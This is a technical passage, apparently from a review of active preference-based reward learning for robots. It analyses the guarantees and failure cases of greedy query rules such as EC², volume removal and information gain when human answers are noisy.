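When all questions cost the same, Golovin and colleagues improve the factor to order log m + log(number of noise patterns) by running EC² with a modified prior. This helps if we assume mistakes are rare. With 100 rewards and exactly one mistake in 50 answers, the two logarithms add up to 8.5. If the person can make up to three mistakes, there are 20,876 patterns and the sum is 14.6. If any of the 50 answers can be wrong, there are 2⁵⁰ patterns and the sum is 39. The constant in front is unspecified, but anything above 1.27 takes the factor past 50. In this last case, each additional question adds 0.69 to the sum, so the factor still grows linearly with N.

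Jia and colleagues obtain a factor of order min(c, r) + log m for a simpler kind of noise, in which some answers are coin flips and the rest are certain. The number c is the largest number of coin-flip questions for any one reward, and r is the largest number of rewards for which any one question is a coin flip. If all 50 answers are noisy for all 100 rewards, min(c, r) is 50, so the bound is no better than asking all 50 questions. The theorem also requires each pair of rewards to have a question that separates them without noise, and the Boltzmann choice model has no such questions. On two test problems, identifying toxic chemicals and learning linear classifiers, the number of questions their adaptive algorithm asked was typically within 20% of an information-theoretic minimum.

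Aiming for certainty about the final decision is also a problem, because it can take many more questions than becoming nearly sure. Suppose two equally likely rewards disagree on all 50 questions, the error rate is 10%, and the system chooses the reward that most of the 50 answers favor. To be certain of this choice, it must wait until one reward has at least 25 answers, which takes about 28 questions on average. A lead of three answers already makes one reward 99.9% probable, and this takes about four questions. Every policy needs the same number of questions in this example, so the greedy rule is optimal, but few designers would want to ask 24 more questions to remove the last 0.1% of doubt.

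*Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri, 2013) instead uses a rule that stops when one candidate's probability reaches a chosen level. It shows that generalized binary search and its noisy variants are in general suboptimal for this aim. The noise in its model is repeatable and depends only on which answer is correct, not on the reward gap.

### Two greedy rules that fail

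The noise copies form groups of hypotheses. Golovin and colleagues show that two popular greedy rules can do very badly at finding the right group.

One of them is generalized binary search, whose objective, version-space mass, does not account for the groups. In the earlier example where only candidate n calls for a different decision, its expected cost is n/2 times the optimum. Noise copies, which pair each reward with each possible pattern of mistakes, can cause the same waste. With 100 rewards and one mistake in 50 answers, there are 5,000 hypotheses. Identifying one hypothesis takes 12.3 bits, but identifying the reward takes only 6.6. The remaining bits identify which answer was wrong.

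The other is information gain measured over groups, meaning the expected fall in the entropy of the distribution over groups. This rule can need on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the optimal strategy, where n is the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,024 groups of two hypotheses each, and the two differ in a hidden bit v. One question reveals v. Ten others each reveal whether a particular binary digit of the group's number equals v. Without v, these ten answers give no information about the group, but together with v they determine it, so 11 questions are enough. Another 1,024 questions each ask whether a particular group is the right one. Only these immediately reduce the expected entropy, so the greedy rule asks them one by one and needs about 512 on average, or 47 times as many as necessary.

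The same result covers value of information (the expected fall in the loss of the best decision) and every other rule that scores a question only by its effect on the groups' probabilities. It does not cover information gain measured over individual hypotheses, which would do well here because the question about v splits the hypotheses evenly. In the n/2 example, information gain over groups would do better, because it would ask the one useful question first.

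The n/log n result also does not prove that information gain about w fails under the Boltzmann choice model, because the hidden bit reverses ten answers together, while Boltzmann errors are independent once w is known. Under this model, such a bit could arise only as part of the reward, when several rewards lead to the same decision.

### Noisy answers in simulation

Golovin and colleagues also tested greedy rules on simulated people who chose between lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 and 10 dollars. The task was to identify which of four theories of choice (expected value, prospect theory, a theory that weighs mean, variance and skewness, and constant relative risk aversion) had produced the answers. They sampled the true theory 1,000 times, fixed each theory's parameters, and generated answers with a softmax rule, which for two options is the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1.

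The greedy rules uncertainty sampling, version-space reduction and value of information identified the theory less accurately than random questions did. Information gain did better than random questions, and EffECXtive, a fast approximation to EC², did better still. When the parameters were also uncertain, both beat random questions, and information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive.

Uncertainty sampling fails because it selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict. A question that is a near-tie under all four theories has an answer close to 50–50, so it gets almost the highest possible score even though the system learns almost nothing from the answer. Value of information can instead score every question zero. This happens when one of two rewards has reached 80% probability and an answer can change the odds by a factor of at most 2.7, because no single answer can then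 change the decision.

This is one simulation with four theories, so the ranking may not carry over to robot trajectories. But it shows that a rule with a near-optimal guarantee for noise-free answers can do worse than chance when answers are noisy.

### Discounting links instead of cutting them

A more direct way to adapt EC² to noise is to keep the original hypotheses and reduce the weight of each link instead of cutting it. The simplest version multiplies the weight by the probability of the observed answer under both linked hypotheses. Chen and colleagues show how this can fail. For example, three hypotheses might have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, with the first two leading to one decision and the third to another. The links between the two groups then have a total weight of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.24.

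One available question has a 50–50 answer under every hypothesis. Either answer multiplies each link's weight by 0.5 × 0.5, so the total weight falls by 0.18. The other question separates the first hypothesis from the other two without error. Its answer removes the entire total of 0.24 with probability 0.2 and removes 0.08 with probability 0.8, for an expected reduction of 0.112. The rule therefore selects the first question, even though its answer gives no information about which hypothesis is true.

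Their own rule, ECED, divides each answer's probability under a hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis's most likely answer, then subtracts an offset so that an uninformative question always scores zero. In the example, the noisy question scores 0 and the useful one scores 0.112. They prove a bound on the number of questions ECED needs, relative to the best policy that reaches a lower error probability. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the highest error rate of any question. At β × gap = 0.1, this factor alone is 400. The proof also requires each question to have the same error rate under every hypothesis. The Boltzmann choice model violates this because the error rate depends on the reward gap, which depends on w.

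ECED nevertheless worked well in experiments outside the theorem's conditions. When Chen and colleagues simulated choices between lotteries with the Boltzmann formula, ECED and the simple discounting rule performed about equally well. In a second task, learning preferences from pairwise comparisons, ECED had the lowest error of all the methods over 1,000 random trials. The simple rule did poorly, possibly because it selected noisy, uninformative questions. ECED reached zero error after about 12 questions when answers were nearly deterministic, but needed many more as the noise increased.

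## Does removing the most volume carry a useful guarantee?

Sadigh and colleagues designed volume removal for continuous reward weights and noisy answers, rather than a finite list of candidates and error-free answers. It scores each question by how much mass the answer is expected to remove from the belief, measured before the belief is rescaled to sum to one. A greedy guarantee holds for this quantity, but a question that shows the person the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score.

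### The formula

Bayes' rule has two steps. The system multiplies the belief at each w by the probability of the answer it received, which is at most 1, so the total mass falls. It then divides by the new total to make the belief sum to one again. Volume removal leaves out the second step when it scores a query. Bıyık and colleagues write the score of a query Q as

E_q [ ∫ ( b(w) − b(w) · P(q | Q, w) ) dw ]

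where q is the option the person picks and the integral covers all weights of length at most 1. The first term is the belief before the answer, and the second is the belief after it, not yet rescaled.

For two options, let p be the probability of the first answer, averaged over the belief. With probability p the person gives that answer and mass p remains. With probability 1 − p they give the other one and mass 1 − p remains. The expected removal is therefore

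1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest, at one half, when p = 1/2. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a more cautious variant that maximises the smaller of the two possible removals. It ranks two-option queries in the same order, because both scores rise as p approaches one half.

### Why the benefit never grows

Suppose the system never rescales its density over w. After several answers, it holds the prior density multiplied by the probability of each answer so far, with total mass M. For a new query, let a and b be the masses that would remain after the first and second possible answers. The two answer probabilities sum to one for every w, so a + b = M. The expected removal Δ is therefore 2ab/(a + b), the same harmonic mean as for generalized binary search. Each further answer multiplies the density everywhere by a number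 no greater than 1, so a and b cannot increase, and neither can Δ. Volume removal is therefore adaptive submodular, even though no answer rules out any w. It is also adaptive monotone, because M never increases.

The same argument works for K options. Let s₁, …, s_K be the shares of M that would remain after each answer. The derivative of the expected removal with respect to the k-th remaining mass is (1 − s_k)² plus the sum of the squares of the other shares, which is never negative.

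Rescaling would break the argument, as the example with three rewards showed. Without rescaling, the greedy bound for a fixed number of questions applies, so ℓ greedy questions remove in expectation at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) times the volume that the best adaptive strategy removes with k questions. Bıyık and Sadigh report the 2017 result with ℓ = k · ln(1/ε), which means that the greedy rule removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy when it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions.

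### Ten questions at a time

Searching for a new query and resampling the belief after every answer keeps the person waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore generate b queries from one belief and update it only after collecting all b answers. They state a theorem that two of their four batch methods remove at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy removes, using b · ln(1/ε) times as many queries.

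Both methods always keep the highest-scoring query in the batch, so each batch contains the query that the one-at-a-time rule would choose. The proof assumes that the other b − 1 queries remove nothing, which is pessimistic but safe because extra answers can't add mass. The methods rank queries by the entropy of the predicted answer rather than by volume removed, but with two options both measures peak at p = 1/2 and give the same order.

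With b = 10 and ε = 0.05, the multiplier is 10 × ln 20, or about 30. If the best strategy needs ten questions to remove some amount of volume, the theorem allows 300 queries to remove 95% of that amount. It also sets aside four kinds of error:

- The program searches a sample of trajectory pairs (500,000 in the experiments), not the whole continuum.
- It uses the approximation min(1, exp(g)) to the Boltzmann choice model, with g the reward gap in favour of the chosen option.
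- It represents the belief by samples of w, 1,000 of them in the experiments.
- A numerical search over continuous trajectories may stop short of the best query, because the problem is not convex.

We could allow for some of these errors, but the bound would be weaker. The last error is helpful, for reasons the theorem does not cover.

### Showing the same trajectory twice

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query whose options are all identical is a global optimum of volume removal. Let p₁, …, p_K be the average predicted probabilities of the K answers. The score is one minus the sum of their squares. Since the probabilities sum to one,

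p₁² + … + p_K² = 1/K + (p₁ − 1/K)² + … + (p_K − 1/K)² ≥ 1/K

so no query can score more than 1 − 1/K. If all K options are the same trajectory, every w assigns each answer probability 1/K, and the query reaches this limit.

The published proof averages the squared probabilities over w, whereas the objective squares the averages. Under the published expression, a question whose answer is certain for any given w would score zero, which contradicts the paper's example. Both expressions have the same upper limit, so the theorem still holds.

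When a question offers two identical options, each answer halves the unscaled belief at every w. Ten such questions leave 1/1,024 of the mass, so they "remove" 99.9% of the volume. Rescaling then multiplies the remainder by 1,024, which restores the original belief exactly.

The paper compares this with a decisive question, where one answer is nearly certain under half the belief and the opposite answer is nearly certain under the other half. The answer eliminates half the weights, but the objective scores the question no higher because it also removes 50% of the volume. Most decisive questions will divide the belief unevenly, and the objective scores those lower.

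| Question | Expected volume removed | Information about w (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 50% | 0 |
| Even split, β × reward gap of 0.1 either way | 50% | 0.0018 |
| Even split, β × reward gap of 1 either way | 50% | 0.16 |
| Decisive, 50–50 split | 50% | 1 |
| Decisive, 40–60 split | 48% | 0.97 |
| Decisive, 20–80 split | 32% | 0.72 |

Here the objective scores a question with identical trajectories strictly higher than a decisive 40–60 question that provides almost a full bit of information. Adding copies raises the score further, and one question with ten identical options removes 90% of the volume.

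Near-ties are more likely than exact copies in a real system. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that assigns equal probability to every reaching speed from 0 to 10 m/s being the right one. To divide the range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A person who could always tell the difference would give a full bit of information, but a real person would be close to guessing.

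### What the volume measures

The remaining mass M is the probability that the system, before asking anything, would have assigned to the exact answers it later received. Like uncertainty sampling, volume removal therefore favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, even if the only reason is that the person chooses almost at random.

In the noise copies of Golovin and colleagues, each hypothesis pairs a reward with a pattern of mistakes. M is the version-space mass of the pairs that match the answers, so volume removal is generalized binary search over these pairs. It therefore tends to use questions to resolve the noise. For example, an answer to a query with identical options eliminates half of the noise patterns for every w but gives no information about which w is correct.

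No two-option question can remove more than half of the current mass in expectation, so no strategy can reduce the expected mass below 2⁻ᵏ in k questions. Asking about identical options every time reaches this limit. If the system may ask such questions, the theorem's "best adaptive strategy" can be one that learns nothing, and a greedy rule can match it and leave the prior unchanged. In the batch example, where the best strategy removes 99.9% of the volume in ten questions, the theorem guarantees only 94.9% after 300 queries, which is less than the 96.9% that five questions with identical options remove.

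The theorem still holds. The greedy rule removes nearly as much volume as any strategy could, but removing volume is not the same as learning. Bıyık and colleagues listed the bound among the method's benefits in 2019, but in their later journal article they point out that it concerns the unnormalised distribution and "does not say much about the learning performance".

A low score still indicates that a question would provide little information. If the system is 99% sure of an answer, the question removes about 2% of the volume and can provide at most 0.08 bits. A useful question must have an answer that is unpredictable because the system doesn't know w. When nearly every w would make the answer to every available question almost certain, nearly all the unpredictability comes from not knowing w, and the volume bound is about as meaningful as the noise-free one. Information gain, which the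 2019 paper proposes as a replacement, subtracts the unpredictability that comes from the person.

### Why the method works anyway

Bıyık and colleagues attribute volume removal's success in earlier experiments to the optimiser's failure to solve the problem exactly. The usual search starts from a pair of trajectories and changes their control inputs in small steps until the score stops rising. Because the score has many peaks, the search may stop at a local optimum where the two trajectories still differ, and that query can be more informative than the global optimum.

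The search can also find a good query when it runs all the way to the maximum score. A two-option query gets a perfect score whenever p = 1/2. With four features, the feature differences that satisfy this equation typically form a three-dimensional surface, and identical trajectories correspond to a single point on it. A search that starts from two clearly different trajectories will probably reach the surface at a different point. But every point on the surface has the same score, so which one the search reaches depends on the starting point and the search method, not on how much the person's answer would reveal.

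For the first question, under a uniform prior over the unit ball, w and −w are equally likely and predict opposite answers, so p is exactly 1/2 for every pair of trajectories and all queries tie. With a finite sample of weights, chance imbalances push most pairs slightly below the maximum, while identical trajectories still score exactly 1/2, which is the maximum.

A better optimiser could therefore make the robot learn more slowly, the opposite of what a greedy guarantee normally implies. The batch theorem ignores optimisation errors, but those errors are partly why the method avoids useless questions.

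Using the approximate choice model to score queries, and not only to speed up sampling, may also help. The approximation min(1, exp(g)) equals the Boltzmann probability of an answer divided by the probability of the more likely answer. With identical options, g = 0, so both answers keep the entire belief and the question removes nothing. A decisive even split still removes half, so a program that scored queries this way would avoid identical options. However, the two approximate values no longer sum to one, which both the identical-options theorem and the proof of diminishing returns above require.

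An earlier paper, *Efficient Touch Based Localization through Submodularity* (Javdani, Klingensmith and colleagues, 2012), used a similar scaling to locate a drill or a door by touch with a robot hand. Its objective is also one minus the remaining unscaled mass. In the simplest version, though, a possible position of the object keeps all its mass if its predicted contact is within a threshold of the observed one, and loses all of it otherwise. A touch with the same predicted result for every position would therefore remove nothing, if the sensor error stays within the threshold. In simulations with 203 candidate movements, this rule reduced uncertainty about as well as information gain did, and chose a touch in 8 seconds instead of 47. So unscaled mass can be a sensible target if ordinary noise doesn't remove any. But these results are for contact sensors, which are much more reliable than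 a person comparing two similar trajectories.

### Volume in the wrong place

Even decisive answers can remove volume that has little bearing on what a robot should do. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) studied a robot that plans paths through an industrial site. A person marks areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits, and the robot learns how much each rule matters from the person's comparisons of paths. All rule weights that lead to the same best path form an equivalence region, and these regions differ greatly in volume. A question can remove a large volume from one big region without changing which path looks best.

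Their alternative also reduces an unscaled belief greedily, but it assigns the belief to regions instead of individual weights. If some weights in a region favour one answer and some favour the other, the model gives both answers probability one half, so a question can still score higher by removing mass from regions it provides no information about. The choice of paths partly limits this problem. Each path shown is the best one for some region, so comparing two different paths separates at least those two regions.

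In 180 simulated trials of 30 questions each, this rule found the correct region in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for volume removal. The median probability of the correct region passed 50% at question 17 under the new rule and never reached 20% under volume removal. The simulated people followed the choice model that volume removal assumes and answered with about 90% accuracy, so a wrong model of the person does not explain the gap. When Wilde and colleagues fixed the accuracy at 80% for every question, the success rate fell to 42% for the new rule and 20% for volume removal.

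The comparison used a modified form of volume removal that chose from a sampled list of paths instead of searching continuous trajectories, and always included the current best path as one option in each query. The result is therefore evidence about the objective more than about the original system. It also shows why excluding identical trajectories would not be enough to make the volume bound useful, because the robot needs to find the right path and the bound counts volume the same wherever it is removed.

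## Does greedily maximising information gain carry a guarantee?

Information gain fixes the main defect of volume removal because it gives a score of zero to any query with identical options. If the person answers without error and every query has two options, greedy selection by information gain also has the same guarantee as generalized binary search. With noisy answers the guarantee is much weaker, because it compares greedy selection only with the best list of questions fixed in advance, not with the best policy for choosing each question based on earlier answers.

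### Two ways to write the score

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 1,000 equally likely rewards has about 10. Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief from one answer q to a query Q:

IG(Q) = H(w) − E_q[ H(w | q) ]

An answer reveals as much about w, on average, as w reveals about the answer. Bıyık and colleagues use this symmetry to rewrite the score as

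IG(Q) = H(q) − E_w[ H(q | w) ]

Here H(q) is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew w exactly, which comes from the person's own randomness. For two options, the formula becomes h(p) minus the average of h(p_w), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). In this formula, p_w is the probability of the first answer under weights w, and p is the average of p_w over the belief.

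In the example of the robot choosing a reaching speed between 0 and 10 m/s, suppose the person loses one unit of reward for every m/s away from their favourite speed, with β = 1. The questions "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" and "2 or 8 m/s?" both divide the belief at 5 m/s. Under that belief, both answers to each question are equally likely, so H(q) is 1 bit and volume removal scores both questions at 50%. But a person choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s is close to guessing, whatever their favourite speed, so the information gain is only 0.007 bits, compared with 0.76 bits for 2 versus 8 m/s.

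The rewritten formula is also easier to compute because it needs only the probabilities of a few answers, not the entropy of a continuous belief. A program averages p_w and h(p_w) over M sampled weight vectors. Bıyık and colleagues note that this takes the same order of computation as volume removal.

### A guarantee claimed and withdrawn

When Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain for reward learning in 2019, they also claimed a greedy guarantee for it. Their theorem states that, for a finite set of queries and ignoring sampling errors, greedy queries are at least 1 − ε times as informative as the optimal sequence once the system has asked log(1/ε) times as many queries. The proof is that mutual information between w and a set of queries is monotone and submodular, and a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher covers greedy maximisation of such functions.

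That classic theorem, as Golovin and Krause describe it, is about selecting a set of k elements, so it doesn't cover a system that reads each answer before picking the next question.

Bıyık and colleagues dropped the claim in their later journal article, writing that information gain has no theoretical guarantee of this kind because it is submodular but not adaptive submodular. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) came to the same conclusion in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, which studies robots that learn several people's rewards at once. They explain that the diminishing returns hold if the system selects all its queries before seeing any answers, but can fail once it sees some.

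### Lower on average, higher after some answers

The two properties differ in what they average over. Suppose the person's errors on different questions are independent once w is known. If the system already has the answers to a set S of questions, a new question q adds on average

H(q | answers to S) − E_w[ H(q | w) ]

The average information gain from asking q is the entropy of its answer given the answers to the questions in S, averaged over what those answers might be, minus the entropy due to the person's own randomness. The averaged entropy never increases as S grows, and the person's randomness doesn't depend on S. The average gain from q therefore never increases as S grows, which is ordinary submodularity.

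Even this can fail without independence. For example, a passing mood might reverse the answers to two questions together half the time. The correct answer to the first question is the same under every w, while the correct answer to the second depends on w. Neither answer alone reveals anything about w, but together they reveal it fully, because the first shows whether the second was reversed.

Adaptive submodularity also rules out an increase in a query's expected gain after any particular set of answers. The example with three rewards, where query A separates reward 1 from the other two and query B separates reward 3 from the other two, shows the difference.

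| | B before A | B after A's answer favours reward 1 | B after A's answer goes against reward 1 | B after A, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.081 bits | 0 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 10% error rate | 0.025 bits | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.022 |

With error-free answers, B is initially worth 0.081 bits because the system is already 99% sure what the person will say. If A rules out reward 1, rewards 2 and 3 are equally likely and B is worth one bit. That happens only 2% of the time, so B's average value after A falls to 0.020 bits. With a 10% error rate, 11.6% of answers to A go against reward 1, mostly by mistake, but such an answer still raises B's value almost sevenfold.

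### What the 2019 argument can still prove

The 2019 theorem is correct if "the optimal sequence" means the best list of k questions fixed before the first answer. The belief after any set of answers serves as a new prior, so diminishing returns apply to every fixed list of questions from that point on. The gap-closing argument for adaptive submodular objectives therefore works here if we replace the best policy with the best list.

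In expectation, greedy selection obtains at least 63% of the information in the best list of k questions after asking k questions, and at least 1 − ε of it after k ln(1/ε) questions. The proof assumes that errors are independent, but they can be any size.

It leaves out the advantage of reacting to answers, which can be very large. Myers and colleagues support their warning with the n/log n result of Golovin and colleagues, but that result concerns information about groups of hypotheses. Robots usually maximise information about w itself, and a different construction covers that case.

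Suppose a reward consists of a hidden number from 1 to 16 and two long lists of hidden bits, and the system can ask three kinds of question:

- A filler question reveals one bit from the first list with a 30% error rate, which is worth 0.12 bits.
- A locating question reveals one binary digit of the hidden number with an error rate of one third, which is worth 0.08 bits. There are many of these for each digit, with independent errors.
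- A prize question belongs to one of the 16 numbers. If that is the hidden number, the answer reveals a new bit from the second list almost without error. Otherwise the two options are tied. At the start this is worth 1/16 of a bit, or 0.06.

Greedy selection asks filler questions for as long as they last, so 1,000 questions yield about 119 bits. A better policy first asks 200 locating questions, 50 for each digit, and takes the majority answers, which identify the hidden number about 97% of the time. It then asks 800 prize questions for that number, worth about 0.97 bits each, or roughly 776 bits in total. Greedy selection therefore gets at most about 15% of what the best policy gets, far below 63%. With more numbers, noisier filler and locating questions, and a longer run, this fraction can get arbitrarily close to zero.

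The Boltzmann choice model allows this construction because the reward gaps can take any values if every question has its own feature. But such a reward has thousands of features, while a robot usually learns a handful of weights. With so few weights, the answers to different questions constrain each other tightly. The construction rules out a constant-factor guarantee for rewards in general, but it is only weak evidence that greedy information gain does badly with four or eight weights.

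### Why error-free answers are still covered

When w determines every answer, the person adds no randomness, so information gain is h(p). With two possible answers, h(p) is highest at an even split and falls as the split becomes less even. The expected removal of version-space mass is 2p(1 − p) times the mass before the question, so it ranks the available questions in the same order. A program that maximises information gain therefore asks the same questions as generalized binary search, provided both break ties the same way.

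The logarithmic bound on the number of questions needed to identify the reward depends only on which questions the system asks, so it also applies to greedy information gain, even though the proof used a different objective. The doubts about the bound's constant still apply. Greedy information gain also has the 63% guarantee for version-space mass, but not a 63% guarantee for information measured in bits.

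The equivalence holds only for two-option queries. Suppose one three-option question divides the belief 50–50–0 and another divides it 70–15–15. The even split removes more mass (50% against 46.5%), but the uneven one provides more information (1.18 bits against 1). The two rules then choose different questions, and the inherited bound no longer applies.

Thinking in bits leads to a much tighter bound when good questions are available. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, assume that until the system has identified the answer, some question always has a predicted probability within u of one half. They prove that greedy information gain then needs on average at most

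H(w) / h(½ + u)

questions. The reasoning is that each question gains at least h(½ + u) bits and the total cannot exceed the entropy at the start. No policy can average fewer than H(w) two-way questions, so 1/h(½ + u) limits how much worse the greedy rule can be than the best policy. Even at u = 0.4, where the system is already 90% sure of the answer, this is only 2.1.

For the grid of 160,000 equally likely cells, u = 0.4 gives a bound of 37 questions, while the original logarithmic factor gives 224. For the three rewards, A's split of 98 to 2 makes u = 0.48, which gives a bound of 1.14 questions. The original logarithmic factor gives 5.7, and the true average is 1.02.

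The guarantee depends on whether such questions exist throughout the run. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked this on two image datasets, where the task was to identify a bird species or a kind of animal from its attributes. They found u = 0.22 for the birds and u = 0.17 for the animals, which give factors of 1.17 and 1.09. A pool of robot trajectories might give values as low, but we would have to check the available splits to know.

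Without that assumption, the greedy rule can perform very poorly even when the answers contain no errors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite problems that Loveland constructed in 1985, in which the greedy rule needs at least n/16 times as many questions as the best policy, where n is the number of candidates. This ratio is compatible with the logarithmic bound only because some candidates in those problems must have exponentially small prior probabilities.

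### The rule for when to stop

Answering questions takes the person time and effort. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost c(Q), measured in the same units as information, and choose the query that maximises information gain minus cost. They state a theorem that stopping is optimal if and only if this maximum is negative. The rule would be convenient because the system would never have to look more than one question ahead.

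The theorem fails on the three-reward example. With error-free answers and a cost of 0.15 bits per question, A is worth 0.141 bits and B is worth 0.081. Both cost more than they are worth, so the rule stops at once. Now consider a system that asks A, and asks B only if A rules out reward 1:

- It gains 0.141 bits from A and, 2% of the time, 1 bit from B, for an expected 0.161 bits.
- It pays 0.15 for A and, 2% of the time, another 0.15 for B, for an expected 0.153.

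The net benefit is about +0.008 bits, so stopping was not optimal.

The proof in the appendix expands the total information from several questions into a sum, where each term is the information from one question given the answers to the earlier ones. It then drops the earlier answers from each term, on the grounds that submodularity means this can only make the term larger. It replaces every term with the value of the best single question, which is negative once its cost is subtracted, so the whole sum must be negative.

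The example contradicts the proof step that removes the earlier answers. That step is valid if the system asks B whatever the answer to A, since B's average value after A is 0.020 bits, below its original 0.081. Asking both questions regardless would not be worthwhile, as it yields 0.161 bits of information at a cost of 0.30. But under the better plan, the system asks B, and incurs its cost, only after the one answer to A that raises B's value to 1 bit. In that case, the proof would replace 1 bit with 0.081.

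The rule still fails when answers are noisy. With a 10% error rate and a penalty of 0.05 bits per question, A alone provides 0.049 bits and B alone 0.025, so the rule again stops without asking anything. But asking A, and then B only if the first answer goes against reward 1, would net about 0.013 bits.

These losses are tiny, but larger ones are easy to construct. Suppose the 2% probability shared by rewards 2 and 3 is instead divided equally among 1,024 rewards, and ten questions each split those rewards in half. At the start, each of the ten is worth 0.081 bits and A is still worth 0.141, so if a question costs 0.15 bits, the rule stops without asking any. A system that asks A, and then the other ten only if reward 1 is ruled out, gains 0.341 bits for an expected cost of 0.18. Stopping therefore forgoes a net gain of 0.16 bits, which is more than the cost of a question.

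The other half of the theorem is sound. If some question is worth at least its cost, asking it and then stopping is at least as good as stopping now. The rule therefore never stops too late, but it can stop too early. This risk is greatest when one reward looks almost certain and telling the unlikely alternatives apart would take more questions.

In their journal article, Bıyık and colleagues call information gain only submodular, but they keep the stopping theorem with the same proof. Their simulations support using the stopping rule in practice. They used 100 simulated people to set the cost level so that stopping would coincide with when the learned weights had settled, then tested it on 100 others. The total of information minus cost was close to the best in every environment. This comparison only covered when to stop along the greedy run, so it would not show whether a different sequence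 of questions would do better.

The same article also claims that a robot learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations first and asking greedy questions afterwards as it does in the reverse order. This is true for a single question, because the robot picks the most informative one given the demonstrations. For several questions, the proof assumes that the greedy sequence is at least as informative as the sequence the robot would have chosen without the demonstrations. Greedy selection does not guarantee this, because the best first question may not be the start of the best sequence.

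### Noisy answers and a finite list of rewards

When answers are noisy, maximising information gain is no longer equivalent to generalized binary search, which then scores every question zero. Information gain still distinguishes good questions from bad ones. If every question had the same error rate under every reward, information gain would rank two-option questions in the same order as volume removal, because subtracting the same amount of randomness from each question leaves the ranking unchanged. Under the Boltzmann choice model, the error rate depends on the reward gap, so the two rankings can differ.

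The argument from bits does survive. If the system always has a question worth at least g bits until it stops, it asks at most H(w)/g questions on average, because the total information can't exceed the entropy of a finite list. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove a bound of this form for answers that are wrong with a fixed probability ε:

H(w) / [ h(½ + u) − h(ε) ]

For the 160,000 cells with ε = 10% and u = 0.2, this gives 42 questions.

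The assumption about u becomes harder to meet as the system gains confidence. When one reward has 99% of the belief and the error rate is 10%, even a question that separates it from all the others has a predicted answer split of 89–11 and provides only 0.025 bits. A system that must become 99% sure can therefore count on little more than 0.025 bits per question near the end. Using that value for the whole run raises the bound for the grid to about 700 questions. The bound also assumes a single error rate, and near-ties push h(ε) towards 1 bit and the denominator towards zero.

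Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Information Maximization*, address the other form of guarantee, the amount of information that greedy selection obtains with a fixed number of questions. They prove that it is close to the maximum in some problems even when noise is persistent. Two conditions matter:

- The answers must be independent once the target is known. Chen and colleagues state this condition when they describe the result in their 2016 paper.
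- The noise must leave the possible true answers sufficiently distinguishable, a property that *Sequential Information Maximization* calls separability. The bound depends on how separable they are.

The greedy policy can fail to select informative tests when separability is too small, and the 2015 paper gives examples of this. The prize questions above show how it can happen, because most of them are coin flips until the system knows the hidden number.

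The independence condition holds if the robot is trying to learn w and the person's errors are independent. It usually fails if the robot is trying to learn only the best behaviour, because several weight vectors lead to the same behaviour but predict different answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing a treatment. Test results may be independent given the patient's condition, but not given the treatment, since several conditions can call for the same treatment. Greedily maximising information about the treatment can then perform arbitrarily badly. A robot that maximises information about w avoids this failure, but it may learn more about w than it needs.

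Separability is the harder condition for comparison queries to meet, because near-ties violate it. A question that is a near-tie under every plausible reward has low information gain. But a question can also be a near-tie under most plausible rewards and decisive under a few, and its information gain then stays low until answers to other questions have made those few rewards likely.

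## What is lost when the questions are continuous trajectories?

All the greedy guarantees so far assume that the system asks the highest-scoring question at every step. When a robot generates the two trajectories itself, no practical method is guaranteed to find that question, and the score is only an estimate. Many systems therefore choose from a candidate pool, which makes an exact search possible, but only among the questions in the pool.

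### Making up a question

A program that synthesises queries can't draw two paths freely, because the robot could not follow most of them. Biyik and colleagues instead describe a query by a starting state x⁰ and two sequences of control inputs, u_A and u_B, such as steering and acceleration. The robot's dynamics then determine every later state:

xᵗ⁺¹ = f(xᵗ, uᵗ)

With T time steps, the search has 2 × T × dim(u) + dim(x⁰) unknowns, where dim(u) is the number of controls. For a car with two controls and 50 time steps, that is 200 numbers plus the starting state. Bıyık and colleagues held each input for ten time steps in their 2019 driving task, which reduces the 200 to 20. They also shortened their tasks to keep the search manageable.

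The search itself is a climb:

1. The program picks random control inputs for both trajectories.
2. It simulates the trajectories, computes their features and scores the query on the sampled weights.
3. It works out how the score would change with a small change to each input.
4. It moves the inputs in a direction that raises the score. A quasi-Newton method uses the slopes from earlier steps to estimate how the surface curves, which helps it choose the direction and length of the step.
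5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no small change improves the score.

The optimizer's final query is a local optimum, and information gain always has more than one. Swapping the two trajectories in a query doesn't change its information gain, so the best query has an equally good counterpart. Halfway between these two queries, both trajectories have the same control inputs and the information gain is zero. Obstacles add more local optima. A car can pass a parked van on the left or on the right, and a series of small improvements may never lead from one to the other.

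Programs therefore often climb from several random starting points. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes a search that starts ten times and keeps the query with the best score. If 5% of starting points lead to the highest peak, ten starts find it 40% of the time and 50 starts find it 92% of the time. The result of a run does not show whether it found the highest peak.

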